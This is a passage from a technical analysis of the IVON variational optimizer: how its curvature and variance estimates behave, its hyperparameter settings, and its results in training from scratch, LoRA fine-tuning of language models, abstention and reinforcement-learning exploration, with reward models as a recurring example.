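A positive value can still be inaccurate. For the low draw in the example, x is about −6.2. The exact curve would reduce h + δ to about 0.002, but the approximation raises it to 14.1, even though this draw should lower it. After the high draw, h would be 28.1. The average over the two draws is 21.1, but a step of one tenth towards the true curvature should give 1.1. The correction prevents a crash at β2 = 0.9, but the resulting variance would be far too small.

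At β2 = 0.99995 the same low draw changes h from 1 to 0.9969, and the correction contributes only about 0.000005. However, it is positive at every step, so it always pushes the curvature up. Its average contribution balances the pull back towards the true curvature when h is too high by about

½ (1 − β2) λ × (average squared gradient).

If m stayed at 1, h would settle near 2.1 with β2 = 0.99995 and near 4 with β2 = 0.999. An h of 4 would make the learned standard deviation about 30% too small. A β2 closer to 1 reduces both this bias and the noise in the variances. The bias also grows with λ, so a setting that suits a small dataset may not suit a large one.

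### Settings and how they fail

Yuesong Shen, first author of the IVON paper, gives starting values in a tutorial on his website, ysngshn. He recommends a learning rate above the usual one for plain gradient descent, β1 = 0.9, and λ equal to the size of the training set. For β2 he suggests a value such as 0.99999, which is closer to 1 than the 0.99995 in the table above. The initial curvature h0 and the weight decay δ need more explanation because they also determine the variances.

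The ysngshn tutorial recommends setting the initial curvature, h0, between 0.01 and 1. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) extends the range down to 0.001 and suggests choosing h0 by the scale of the gradients, so that the curvature estimate converges faster. Suppose λ is 100,000 and δ is 0.0001. With h0 = 0.001, training starts with a standard deviation of 0.095 on every weight. That is about six times the size of a typical initial weight in a layer with 4,096 inputs, which is around 0.016. With h0 = 1, the standard deviation is 0.003, and the samples barely differ from the mean. According to Shen, a small h0 makes training noisy and unstable, while a large one makes it almost deterministic.

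The choice of h0 also has a lasting effect, because the slow average that removes noise from h also preserves its starting value. At β2 = 0.99995, h retains 95% of h0 after 1,000 steps, 37% after 20,000 and less than 1% after 100,000. h0 therefore influences h throughout a short fine-tuning run but has little effect by the end of a long training run from scratch.

This could hide the uncertainty that matters most in a reward model. If the weight that matters only for Hungarian legal text has a true curvature of 0.001, with δ = 0.001 and λ = 1000, its correct standard deviation is 0.71. But if h starts at 0.1 and training lasts 1,000 steps, the reported standard deviation is only about 0.10. The weight would look well constrained by the data because the average had too little time to fall. Starting too low causes the opposite error. With h0 = 0.001, a weight with a true curvature of 0.5 would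 finish with a standard deviation of about 0.2 instead of 0.045. A developer who fine-tunes briefly should therefore check how much the variances change with h0 before treating them as evidence.

Both team-approx-bayes and Shen recommend values of the weight decay δ similar to those for Adam. In IVON, δ also limits the variance. A weight with no measured curvature has a standard deviation of 1/√(λδ), the same as the prior's. For λ = 100,000 and δ = 0.0001, it is 0.32. A much smaller δ allows very noisy weights, while a larger one pulls the means towards zero and reduces the uncertainty. Training on ten times as many examples with the same δ narrows the prior by a factor of √10, so δ has to shrink as λ grows to keep the prior the same.

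**Weight samples per step.** IVON usually draws one weight sample per step, though Shen notes that more samples can improve training. Each additional sample needs another forward and backward pass, so two samples roughly double the computation. When training runs on several devices, each can draw its own sample for its share of the minibatch, so eight devices provide eight samples without any extra passes. This reduces the noise that comes from all examples sharing one draw, which a larger minibatch alone cannot remove.

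Ghosh, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability*, worked out how sampling noise affects stability. They analysed a simpler method than IVON, with a fixed σ and plain gradient steps of size α. For one weight with curvature h, its optimum at w* and S samples per step, their condition for the expected loss to fall is equivalent to

h < (2/α) × (m − w*)² / ((m − w*)² + σ²/S).

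Without noise, the step size limit is 2/α. If the mean is one standard deviation from the optimum, the limit falls to half of that with one sample and to 89% of it with eight. A larger variance or fewer samples therefore make a given step size less stable.

When the curvature in a real network exceeds the limit, the loss often oscillates instead of diverging, and the weights move to a flatter region where the curvature is back near the limit. On CIFAR-10, Ghosh and colleagues found lower curvature and higher test accuracy with sampling noise than with ordinary gradient descent, across three types of network. They saw similar behaviour when the method also learned the variances. Some noise therefore seems to help. The curvature IVON measures also depends partly on the noise it adds, because the noise influences which region of the loss the weights end up in.

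Training with IVON can still fail. In *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a rival method, IVON diverged on 14 of 20 random seeds on a network of only 83 weights. The settings came from an exhaustive search over the learning rate, β2 and δ. But the comparison doesn't list h0 among IVON's settings, and it describes IVON as averaging squared gradients, which Algorithm 1 does not do. In one run that converged, IVON's negative log-likelihood outside the range of the training data was −0.40, better than the rival method's 0.54. The experiment is weak evidence about large networks, but it shows that IVON, which the group calls a "drop-in replacement for Adam", doesn't always train without trouble.

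### Time, memory and remaining limits

IVON spends most of its extra time drawing a random number for every weight. Shen reports almost no overhead in image classification. For GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019, he reports less than 20% overhead compared with Adam, and says better-optimised code could reduce it further. By comparison, VOGN took about 70% longer per pass on ImageNet. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026), which uses IVON for reinforcement learning of language models, cites earlier work showing that IVON's overhead is low and attributes that overhead mainly to the sampling code.

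IVON needs as much long-term memory as Adam, three numbers per weight, because it stores only m, g and h and computes σ from h whenever it needs a sample. For the largest GPT-2 model in the experiments, with 773 million weights, these numbers take 9.3 gigabytes at 32-bit precision under either optimizer. During the forward and backward pass, however, IVON has to hold the weight sample as well as the mean, which takes up to 3.1 gigabytes more. With LoRA, the extra copy covers only the small added matrices.

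Using the uncertainty after training takes more compute than learning it. A developer can run the network once with the mean weights, but Shen warns that the uncertainty estimates are then about as poor as those from Adam. Posterior averaging needs a separate run for each weight sample, and he finds that 16 to 64 samples are typically enough. For a reward model that scores 256 candidate responses to a prompt, using 16 samples requires 4,096 runs instead of 256.

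Batch normalisation, a type of layer common in image networks, causes a different problem. During training, it rescales each unit's activations using their mean and standard deviation in the current minibatch. At test time, it uses running averages of these statistics from training. Because IVON keeps sampling new weights during training, the averages don't exactly fit the mean weights or a new weight sample. The developer can recompute them for the weights in use, but this requires more passes through some of the data. Most language models use layer normalisation, which computes its statistics separately for each input, so reward models built from them largely avoid the problem.

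## Results when networks are trained from scratch

A network trained from scratch starts from random weights. Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 language models and image classifiers this way and claim that IVON "consistently matches or outperforms Adam".

### GPT-2

The language models came in three sizes and were trained on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Training used 49.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to team-approx-bayes. The baseline was AdamW, the version of Adam that most developers use for language models. It applies weight decay separately from the gradient step. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative log-likelihood per token, so a perplexity of 13 corresponds to a choice among 13 equally likely tokens.

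| Weights | AdamW perplexity | IVON perplexity | Difference in loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 18.1 | 17.9 | 0.011 nats |
| 355 million | 14.5 | 14.1 | 0.028 nats |
| 773 million | 13.0 | 12.6 | 0.031 nats |

For the middle model, the gain from using IVON instead of AdamW is about a quarter of the gain from enlarging the model from 355 to 773 million weights with AdamW. The advantage does not shrink with size, though three sizes are too few to establish a trend and rounding could change each perplexity difference by up to 0.1. Sampling also makes IVON slower, and using that extra time to train on more text with AdamW might close the gap for the smallest model.

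These runs are good evidence that variational training works at this size. They provide much less evidence about the variances, because a network's perplexity at its mean weights doesn't depend on the variances.

### ImageNet

For image classification, Shen and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard network with about 25 million weights, on ImageNet.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2% | 0.066 |
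| SGD | 76.6% | 0.038 |
| IVON | 77.5% | 0.022 |

IVON leads AdamW by 2.3 percentage points and SGD, the stronger baseline here, by 0.9 points. team-approx-bayes notes that AdamW consistently does worse than SGD on image classification and starts to overfit in long runs without early stopping. IVON did not overfit in this way. Some of its lead over AdamW may therefore be due to the length of training, and stopping AdamW earlier might reduce the difference.

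The improvement in calibration is larger. IVON's predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 2 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for SGD and 7 for AdamW. However, a developer can often lower an ordinary network's ECE after training by using held-out images to rescale its probabilities, so a low ECE on familiar images is weak evidence that the variance of each weight is right.

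### What posterior averaging adds

The IVON results on images come from averaging the predictions of 64 weight samples. team-approx-bayes reports that additional samples hardly change accuracy but greatly improve the negative log-likelihood. IVON's accuracy therefore comes mostly from the mean weights that training finds, and much of the improvement in its predicted probabilities comes from averaging.

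Averaging too few samples can make predictions worse. For the parabolic loss used earlier, the expected loss at a weight sample exceeds the loss at the mean by ½hσ² for each weight. With σ² = 1/(λ(h + δ)), this comes to

h / (2λ(h + δ)),

or about 1/(2λ) for a weight that the data constrain well. If a network has 100,000 such weights and λ is one million, a single sample costs about 0.05 nats. That is more than the whole difference between IVON and AdamW on GPT-2. Averaging over many samples cancels much of the noise and can then give better predictions than the mean weights. On GPT-2, Shen and colleagues needed more than eight samples before averaging helped.

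In some networks it doesn't help even then. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) applies IVON to TabICLv2, a transformer that takes a table of labelled rows and predicts the labels of new ones. On 170 classification datasets, the smallest version had these negative log-likelihoods:

| Weights used for prediction | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Mean weights | 0.4464 |
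| 1 sample | 0.4558 |
| 8 samples | 0.4493 |
| 16 samples | 0.4488 |
| 32 samples | 0.4484 |
| 64 samples | 0.4489 |

With up to 16 samples, the averaged predictions were significantly worse than those of the mean weights. With 32 or 64 samples, the difference was no longer significant, but averaging never did better. The next larger version showed the same pattern up to 16 samples.

This may be because prior-data fitted networks learn from synthetic datasets, which developers can generate in any quantity. With so much data, too little epistemic uncertainty may remain for averaging to help much. The largest GPT-2 model also had plenty of data, at about 64 tokens per weight. A reward model trained on a few thousand comparisons has far less, so averaging could help more there.

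### Comparison with deep ensembles

Shen and colleagues also compared IVON with other uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10. IVON gave the best overall results among methods that train a single model. A deep ensemble of five ordinary networks did better than one IVON model, with a negative log-likelihood of 0.198 against 0.219. These values correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of 0.82 and 0.80 for the correct class.

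The ensemble takes five times as much compute to train, but each prediction takes only five runs, compared with 64 for IVON with 64 samples. A developer who makes many predictions, for example by scoring hundreds of candidate responses to every prompt, could use less compute overall with the ensemble.

Multi-IVON combines the two approaches by training five IVON models independently and drawing weight samples from all of them, so the posterior approximation is a mixture of five Gaussians. It reached a negative log-likelihood of 0.179, better than the ordinary ensemble, but its ECE was worse. This is probably because it was underconfident. When models disagree, averaging makes their probabilities less extreme, while the combined prediction is right more often than any one model's, so the predicted probabilities can fall below the observed frequencies.

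The gain from Multi-IVON also shows that one IVON model misses part of the uncertainty. A single Gaussian describes the weights around one solution, and networks trained from other random starting points reach solutions that make different errors.

*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025), an outside study, compared ensembles of ordinary networks with ensembles of approximate posteriors, including IVON and SWAG, at various sizes. It used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative. Once the ensembles were large enough, those made of ordinary networks consistently did better on familiar data. Ensembles of approximate posteriors did better on unfamiliar data. The advantage of five-member Multi-IVON may therefore not last as the ensemble grows.

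### Unfamiliar images and a reference posterior

Shen and colleagues tested whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs by running the CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. IVON separated these from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.892, compared with 0.867 for SGD and 0.893 for VOGN. IVON's uncertainty was therefore about as good as VOGN's and required less computation. With IVON, a random house number still received a lower uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 image about one time in nine.

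team-approx-bayes shows a similar pattern with photographs of flowers. The SGD network was confident on most of them, while IVON's predictions were more spread out across the classes. Bayes by Backprop did worst, and the results for SWAG and MC dropout were too close to IVON's to rule those methods out.

Evidence from simpler problems is mixed. In a one-dimensional regression example from team-approx-bayes, the predictions from IVON's weight samples spread apart where there were no data. *VIKING* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports that a network trained with IVON on points from a sine wave fitted the data well, but that its samples were uninformative about the uncertainty. The initial curvature h0 or the length of training could explain the difference.

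These tests measure how useful a method's uncertainty estimates are. The 2021 competition at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, instead measured how closely each method matched the exact posterior. The organisers scored predictions by their closeness to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that can approximate the posterior closely but takes far too much computation for routine use. An early version of IVON won the competition.

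The win is the most direct evidence that IVON's posterior approximation is good, but it shows only that IVON came closer to the reference than the other entries did. The scoring also compared predictions, in which errors in the variances of individual weights can cancel because each prediction combines many weights. Nobody has an equally good reference posterior for a network the size of GPT-2.

### Predicting test loss from the variances

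Shen and colleagues found a use for the variances that depends on their size as well as their ranking. Suppose one removes a single training example and trains the network again. The prediction on that example moves away from its label, and the distance is approximately

prediction error × prediction variance.

The error is the difference between the label and the current prediction. The variance measures how much the prediction changes across weight samples. If the other examples already determine the prediction, its variance is small and removing this example makes little difference.

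For linear regression with a noise variance of 1, the approximation is easy to check. Suppose an example's label lies 2 units above the prediction, and the prediction variance is 0.1. Under the formula, removing this example would lower the prediction by 0.2 and raise the error to 2.2. The exact error is 2/(1 − 0.1), or about 2.22.

Applying this shift to every training example and averaging the resulting losses gives an estimate of the loss on unseen data, without retraining the network or using a held-out set. Shen and colleagues report that IVON predicts test loss accurately in this way. Variances ten times too large would make the predicted shifts ten times too large, so the result suggests that the variances are roughly the right size on ordinary data. This evidence doesn't extend to unfamiliar inputs, because the calculation only uses predictions on training examples.

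The same product identifies atypical training examples. On ImageNet, images with a low value looked typical of their labelled category, and those with a high value looked unusual for it. A developer could check the high-value images for wrong labels. The calculation takes little compute with IVON because the variances are available throughout training.

### Flat minima and the source of the accuracy gain

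The mean weights may be more accurate because IVON adds noise during training, which can move a network towards flat minima. Many researchers expect networks at flat minima to do better on new data. Ghosh and colleagues, half of whom also worked on the IVON paper, analysed simpler methods and then tested the idea with IVON.

Preconditioned sharpness is the largest curvature of the loss after rescaling each direction as the optimizer does. It usually settles near 2/α with Adam, but it stayed lower in training with IVON. Reducing the temperature, which shrinks the posterior, made the sharpness rise again, as one would expect if weight noise keeps it low.

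In experiments with the simpler method on CIFAR-10, replacing Gaussian noise with noise from a Student-t distribution, which produces large deviations more often, led the networks to still flatter regions and higher test accuracy. Noise can therefore improve accuracy even if its distribution matches the posterior poorly, so IVON's accuracy is weaker evidence that its variances are correct.

*Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) connects variational learning to label smoothing, a known way of improving networks by training them towards slightly softened labels instead of full certainty. Variational learning has a similar effect, but its strength differs between examples.

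Ghosh and colleagues found that IVON reached lower values of the variational objective with larger learning rates and smaller batches. They suggest that unfavourable settings, rather than the variational approach itself, may explain some of the poor results in earlier work. Likewise, good results from a team that has spent years tuning these settings may be hard for others to reproduce.

### Tests by other groups

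The finding that IVON trains about as well as AdamW or SGD is more reliable than the ranking of single-model methods on CIFAR-10. AdamW and SGD are well-established baselines on the benchmarks that IVON's developers used, but other uncertainty methods can depend heavily on tuning, as MC dropout did on ImageNet.

Other groups have mostly used IVON on smaller problems. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* trained a six-layer transformer with about 19 million weights on modular arithmetic. Each task had a hidden rule of the form z = ax + by (keeping only the remainder after division), and the network had to infer a and b from examples in its input. The study compared IVON with ordinary training followed by a Laplace approximation on the last layer, with four random seeds per setting.

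Both IVON and ordinary training reached high accuracy on new rules when training included at least 256 rules and the inputs were familiar. When the rules and the inputs were both new, ordinary training succeeded across a wider range of settings, and IVON became competitive only when training used the largest shares of the available inputs. The epistemic uncertainty of both methods fell sharply at the point where the network began to generalise, so IVON's uncertainty tracked generalisation even though its accuracy was lower when both rules and inputs were new.

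IVON often diverged in *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)*, which searched values of β2 only up to 0.9999, below the 0.99999 that Shen suggests. Each run had 500 steps because every step used all 200 training examples. After 500 steps at 0.9999, h0 still has 95% of the weight in the curvature average. A diagonal Laplace approximation, which uses a diagonal Gaussian as IVON does, had a median negative log-likelihood of 0.77 on the same kind of problem, about as good as the rival method's 0.82. This suggests that IVON's failures came more from its training procedure at these settings than from the shape of its posterior.

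None of these outside studies repeats the GPT-2 or ImageNet experiments. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, from August 2026, still cites the original paper for the claim that IVON performs about as well as AdamW. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026) takes its IVON-trained ResNet-50 networks from earlier work. As of October 2026, no known published run uses IVON to train a network larger than the 773-million-weight GPT-2 from scratch, though one may exist. The known experiments with billions of weights start from language models already trained with another optimizer.

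## Results when large language models are fine-tuned

Reward models resemble fine-tuned language models more than networks trained from scratch, because most developers build them by adapting a pretrained language model with a limited set of comparisons. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) argues that weight uncertainty is more useful in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated, whereas fine-tuned models tend to be overconfident. Fine-tuning uses much less data, which leaves more uncertainty about the weights. It also takes far less compute, which makes the extra computation for a posterior more manageable.

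Fine-tuning can make a language model severely overconfident. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen3 language model on a small version of WinoGrande, a set of sentences that each have a blank and two candidate words to fill it. Accuracy rose from 51% to 76%, but the negative log-likelihood worsened from 1.66 to 2.61. A model that gave both words a probability of 0.5 would score 0.69. The fine-tuned model answered more questions correctly but was far too sure of its wrong answers. The task resembles a reward model's because the model learns from a small dataset to pick the better of two candidates, although it outputs the letter of an option instead of a separate score for each.

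### A posterior on the LoRA matrices

Three methods put a posterior on the LoRA matrices A and B and leave the pretrained weights fixed. For a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, rank-8 adapters add about 6 million, so the posterior covers less than 0.1% of the network. The methods differ in when they estimate the variances and which matrices they treat as uncertain.

Laplace-LoRA, which Yang and colleagues later used for reward models, applies the Laplace approximation to the LoRA matrices A and B after ordinary training. It measures the curvature of the loss in a further pass through the training data, then inverts the curvature to get the covariance Σ of a Gaussian over the LoRA weights. The method treats each output as a linear function of these weights near their trained values. The variance of the output is then JᵀΣJ, where J is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights.

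A full curvature matrix for 6 million weights would have 36 trillion entries. Yang and colleagues therefore approximate the curvature for each LoRA matrix by combining two smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. This Kronecker factorisation keeps some of the correlations between weights, all of which a diagonal Gaussian discards. The straight-line approximation needs the gradient of every output. This is impractical for a language model that chooses among all the tokens in its vocabulary, but not for a reward model, which has only one output.

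**BLoB** learns the variances during training with Bayes by Backprop, but only for A. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, chose this asymmetry because of how LoRA starts. Each entry of BA is a sum of products of one weight b from B and one weight a from A. If the two weights have independent Gaussian distributions with means m_b and m_a, the variance of their product is

m_b²σ_a² + m_a²σ_b² + σ_a²σ_b².

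LoRA starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so the model initially behaves exactly like the pretrained one. If B is fixed in each forward pass, the variance starts at zero, and noise enters only as B moves away from zero. Any noise in B makes the last two terms of the variance positive, so the outputs fluctuate before the model has learned anything. Each weight in A also affects a whole column of the full matrix W + BA, so the entries in a column become correlated even though the weights in A are independent.

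Wang and colleagues also used flipout, because all the examples in a minibatch would otherwise share one weight sample. Flipout multiplies the noise by random signs that differ between examples. When Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on WinoGrande's small training set, these changes raised accuracy from 56.5% with plain Bayes by Backprop on A to 69.1% with BLoB.

IVON-LoRA gives both LoRA matrices, A and B, a distribution and trains them with IVON instead of AdamW. In *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025) kept the early noise small by setting h0 = 0.005 and λ = 500,000, which gives each weight an initial standard deviation of about 0.02. Sampling the weights took 1.0 millisecond and the IVON update took 0.5, compared with 167 milliseconds for the forward and backward passes. Cong and colleagues note that the distribution over BA isn't Gaussian, because it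 comes from products of Gaussian variables.

### Accuracy and calibration on reasoning questions

Cong and colleagues compared the three methods on Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about 3 billion weights. They fine-tuned it separately on six datasets: two sizes of WinoGrande, three sets of multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA), and BoolQ, which has true-or-false questions about a passage. The table gives averages over the six datasets, with five runs on each.

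| Method | Basis of the predictions | Accuracy | ECE | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | One weight setting | 79.5% | 0.187 | 1.74 |
| Laplace-LoRA | Straight-line approximation | 79.2% | 0.082 | 0.55 |
| BLoB | 10 weight samples | 78.4% | 0.054 | 0.52 |
| IVON-LoRA | 10 weight samples | 80.7% | 0.101 | 0.65 |
| BLoB | Mean weights | 80.1% | 0.109 | 0.65 |
| IVON-LoRA | Mean weights | 80.8% | 0.133 | 0.80 |

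IVON-LoRA had the highest accuracy but the worst calibration of the three Bayesian methods. Its advantage is that it loses almost no accuracy from posterior averaging, while BLoB loses 1.7 percentage points. Posterior averaging also made BLoB better calibrated but less accurate in the original experiments on Llama 2 7B. Across the same six datasets, averaging ten samples reduced its ECE from 0.121 to 0.051 and its accuracy from 78.7% to 77.6%.

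The averages don't show the large differences between datasets. On BoolQ, the largest, IVON-LoRA had the best ECE (0.012) and the best negative log-likelihood (0.33) of all the methods. On the small version of WinoGrande, its negative log-likelihood was 1.04, much better than AdamW's 3.27 but worse than the 0.69 obtained by giving both answers equal probability. BLoB scored 0.67 and Laplace-LoRA 0.60. IVON-LoRA's calibration was therefore weakest on the dataset with the fewest training questions, where a good estimate of uncertainty matters most.

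The settings may explain part of this weakness. Cong and colleagues used λ = 500,000 for the three smallest datasets and one million for the others, although each dataset has fewer than 10,000 training questions. A λ that large makes the posterior narrow, so the weight samples give similar predictions. With β2 = 0.9998 and 5,000 steps, the initial curvature h0 also still had a coefficient of about 0.37 in the final curvature average.

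Part of AdamW's poor calibration probably comes from repeated training on the same questions. In 5,000 steps with eight questions each, a model sees each of the 640 questions in the small WinoGrande set more than 60 times. Stopping earlier would probably have made AdamW less overconfident. Yang and colleagues examined this for Laplace-LoRA by testing the model every 1,000 steps, and they expect their method to help even with early stopping. For a reward model that sees each comparison only once or twice, the gain over ordinary training could be smaller than in the table.

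Laplace-LoRA did clearly worse without correlations between weights. When Cong and colleagues kept only the diagonal of the curvature, its ECE was 0.199, slightly worse than AdamW's, and its accuracy fell to 76.4%. However, BLoB, which uses a diagonal Gaussian over A, had the lowest ECE, so a diagonal posterior on LoRA weights doesn't necessarily give poor calibration.

Samplawski and colleagues at the research institute SRI, who had no part in IVON, question how much researchers can conclude from results on these datasets. Their benchmark includes BLoB and Laplace-LoRA but not IVON. On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning raised a Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%, so there was little for any method to learn. On WinoGrande, the methods' performance became similar as the training set grew.

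They also found that temperature scaling, which rescales a model's probabilities with a single number fitted on held-out data, was often competitive with the Bayesian methods. (This temperature is unrelated to the temperature T of a posterior.) In a reward model, temperature scaling would multiply every score by the same constant, which leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. So if temperature scaling can match a method's improvement in ECE, that improvement is not evidence that the method would help select better responses.

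Tests on less familiar questions are more relevant. Cong and colleagues took the models they had fine-tuned on OpenBookQA's elementary science and gave them college-level questions in chemistry, physics, biology, computer science and mathematics. Average results over the five subjects were:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 42.1% | 0.342 | 2.16 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 42.1% | 0.119 | 1.37 |
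| BLoB | 39.6% | 0.120 | 1.29 |
| IVON-LoRA | 41.8% | 0.120 | 1.27 |

All three Bayesian methods had about a third of AdamW's calibration error, and IVON-LoRA no longer did worse than the others. But each was less well calibrated here than on OpenBookQA, where their ECEs ranged from 0.038 to 0.076. Assigning equal probabilities to the four options in each question would give a negative log-likelihood of 1.39, and none of the models did much better than that.

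### Removing the most uncertain weights

For the IVON-LoRA results on reasoning questions, Cong and colleagues added a step they call uncertainty-guided pruning, which the other methods lacked. After training, they set to zero the 10% of weights in each LoRA matrix with the largest variances and kept them at zero in every weight sample. These weights have the smallest estimated curvature, so they should matter least to the training loss.

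Pruning a small fraction of the weights clearly improved calibration and left accuracy about the same or slightly higher. Cong and colleagues pruned up to half of the weights, and at every level, choosing them by variance gave better accuracy and log-likelihood than choosing them at random. IVON's variances therefore help identify which LoRA weights matter. Like the pruning test of Blundell and colleagues, this result supports the ranking of the variances but does not show whether their sizes are accurate.

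IVON can also improve results without pruning. Cong and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, DeBERTa-v3-base, on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and used the unpruned mean weights. The average score was 88.1, compared with 87.6 for LoRA with AdamW.

But pruning might harm a reward model. It would tend to remove weights such as the one that matters only for Hungarian legal text, along with their contribution to the spread of scores. The model may then be better calibrated on familiar comparisons but no longer produce a wide spread of scores on unfamiliar ones. Cong and colleagues did not test whether pruning makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect.

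### Combining answers from several weight samples

In multiple-choice tasks, posterior averaging means averaging the probabilities of a few options. Free text is harder to average, because two correct answers can have different wording. Minimum Bayes risk decoding avoids this problem by sampling several complete answers and choosing the one that agrees best with the others:

chosen answer = the y with the highest average of u(y, y′) over the sampled answers y′.

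The utility u measures how well two answers agree. For a mathematics problem, it can be 1 if the final numbers match and 0 if they don't, which turns the method into a majority vote. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) extends the method to weight uncertainty by drawing the answers from several weight samples. A single model may repeat the same mistake in most of its answers, so that the wrong answer wins the vote, while models with different weights may make different mistakes.

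Cong and colleagues compared AdamW with IVON-LoRA by fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, and testing it on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. The model produced 32 answers per problem in each case. It solved 66.9% of the problems when trained with AdamW and 68.3% when trained with IVON-LoRA and run with the mean weights. Drawing eight answers from each of four weight samples raised this to 68.7%. Most of the gain over AdamW therefore came from the mean weights, and the additional 0.4 points correspond to about five of the 1,319 test problems.

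The posterior became more useful as the number of answers increased, and the improvement reached 3.7% with 512 answers from 64 weight samples. Pruning was essential to these gains. Cong and colleagues suggest this is because sampling the most uncertain weights can damage the model. On Conala, a set of short Python programming tasks, IVON-LoRA produced code whose syntax matched the reference solutions slightly better, but AdamW scored slightly higher on two broader measures of similarity.

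The GSM8K experiment provides little evidence about the size of the learned variances. Cong and colleagues used β2 = 0.99999 and trained for about 2,800 steps (six passes through about 7,500 problems in batches of 16), so h0 still had 97% of the weight in the curvature average at the end. The sampled models differed from one another, but the amount of noise depended heavily on the chosen values of h0 and λ.

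### Declining to answer

A user who doesn't trust a prediction can ignore it. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* tests whether IVON makes this easier, in a model that answers multiple-choice questions about sound recordings. The questions ask which marine mammal is calling, in what order sounds occur, or what is happening in a complex scene. The model was Qwen2.5-Omni 3B with LoRA, and the training set had about 8,100 questions. Averages over ten runs, weighted by the number of questions of each kind, were:

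| Measure | AdamW | IVON, mean weights | IVON, 8 weight samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.45% | 80.97% | 80.97% |
| ECE | 0.157 | 0.112 | 0.095 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Coverage at 5% error | 41.8% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Coverage at 1% error | 3.8% | 16.6% | 19.5% |

In the coverage tests, the model answers a question only if the probability of its preferred option exceeds a threshold. Coverage is the largest share of questions it can answer while keeping the error rate among those answers below a given limit. With an error limit of 5%, the model could answer 58% of the questions when trained with IVON and using eight weight samples, compared with 42% when trained with AdamW.

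Improved coverage is better evidence than a lower ECE, because coverage depends on whether the model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. Making all the probabilities less extreme would do little to change how the answers rank by confidence. The mean weights alone gave most of the improvement, and using four or fewer samples could give lower accuracy and coverage than using the mean weights.

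The coverage figures are probably somewhat optimistic for practical use, since finding the largest possible share requires knowing which answers are correct, and a user would have to choose the threshold beforehand. The test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, and the experiment includes neither BLoB nor Laplace-LoRA. The confidence measure was the probability of the preferred option, which combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, so the experiment doesn't show whether disagreement between weight samples identifies errors by itself.

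### Exploration during reinforcement learning

IVON's posterior can also supply variety during training. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* introduces 3PO, a family of methods that draw policies from an IVON posterior during reinforcement learning. The tasks are mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check, so there is no reward model to exploit.

The baseline is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used training method. For each problem, the policy writes a group of responses, 16 in these experiments, and each response gets the advantage

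(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely. If all 16 responses are wrong, or all are right, every reward equals the average and the policy learns nothing from that problem. Developers can make the responses more varied by flattening the next-token probabilities, but this doesn't change which token is most likely, and too much flattening produces nonsense. Adding noise to the weights can change how the tokens rank by probability.

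The most successful variant, C3PO, draws four weight samples, generates four of the 16 responses with each, and computes the advantages over the whole group. On Olmo 3 with 7 billion weights, it averaged 44.04 across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 42.99 for GRPO. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the averages were 46.88 and 45.37. In three repetitions on Olmo 3, C3PO beat GRPO each time, by an average of 0.89 points. It also solved more problems on which GRPO's whole group had failed than GRPO solved where C3PO's whole group had failed. A variant that used only one weight sample per training step did slightly worse than GRPO on Olmo 3, so the benefit seems to come from mixing several policies in one group.

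These results show that the posterior produces useful diversity, but not that its uncertainty is correct. Exploration requires noise large enough to produce new responses and small enough to keep them sensible. On Olmo 3, C3PO worked at λ = 10⁹, fell below GRPO at 10¹⁰ and collapsed to a score of zero at 10⁸. The value of λ that trains the policy best need not reflect how much the data reveal about the weights.

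Two further experiments give conflicting evidence on whether the learned variances mattered. In the first, C3PO's score fell to 42.12, below GRPO's, when the noise kept the same overall size but had equal variance on every weight. This suggests that the differences between variances helped, although the comparison seems to rest on a single run. In the second, C3PO started from curvature values that IVON had learned while fine-tuning the model on about 2 million examples, instead of from a constant h0. This made no clear difference, probably because fewer than 8% of the learned values differed from h0 by more than a tenth. The posterior had almost the same variance for every weight, even after much more fine-tuning than most reward models receive.

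## What a diagonal Gaussian gets wrong about predictions

IVON's variances can be wrong if training ends too early, for example while the initial curvature h0 still dominates the running average. But the best possible diagonal Gaussian can still give a prediction the wrong uncertainty, even in a model with only two weights, because it leaves out the correlations between weights.

### Two weights that share their data

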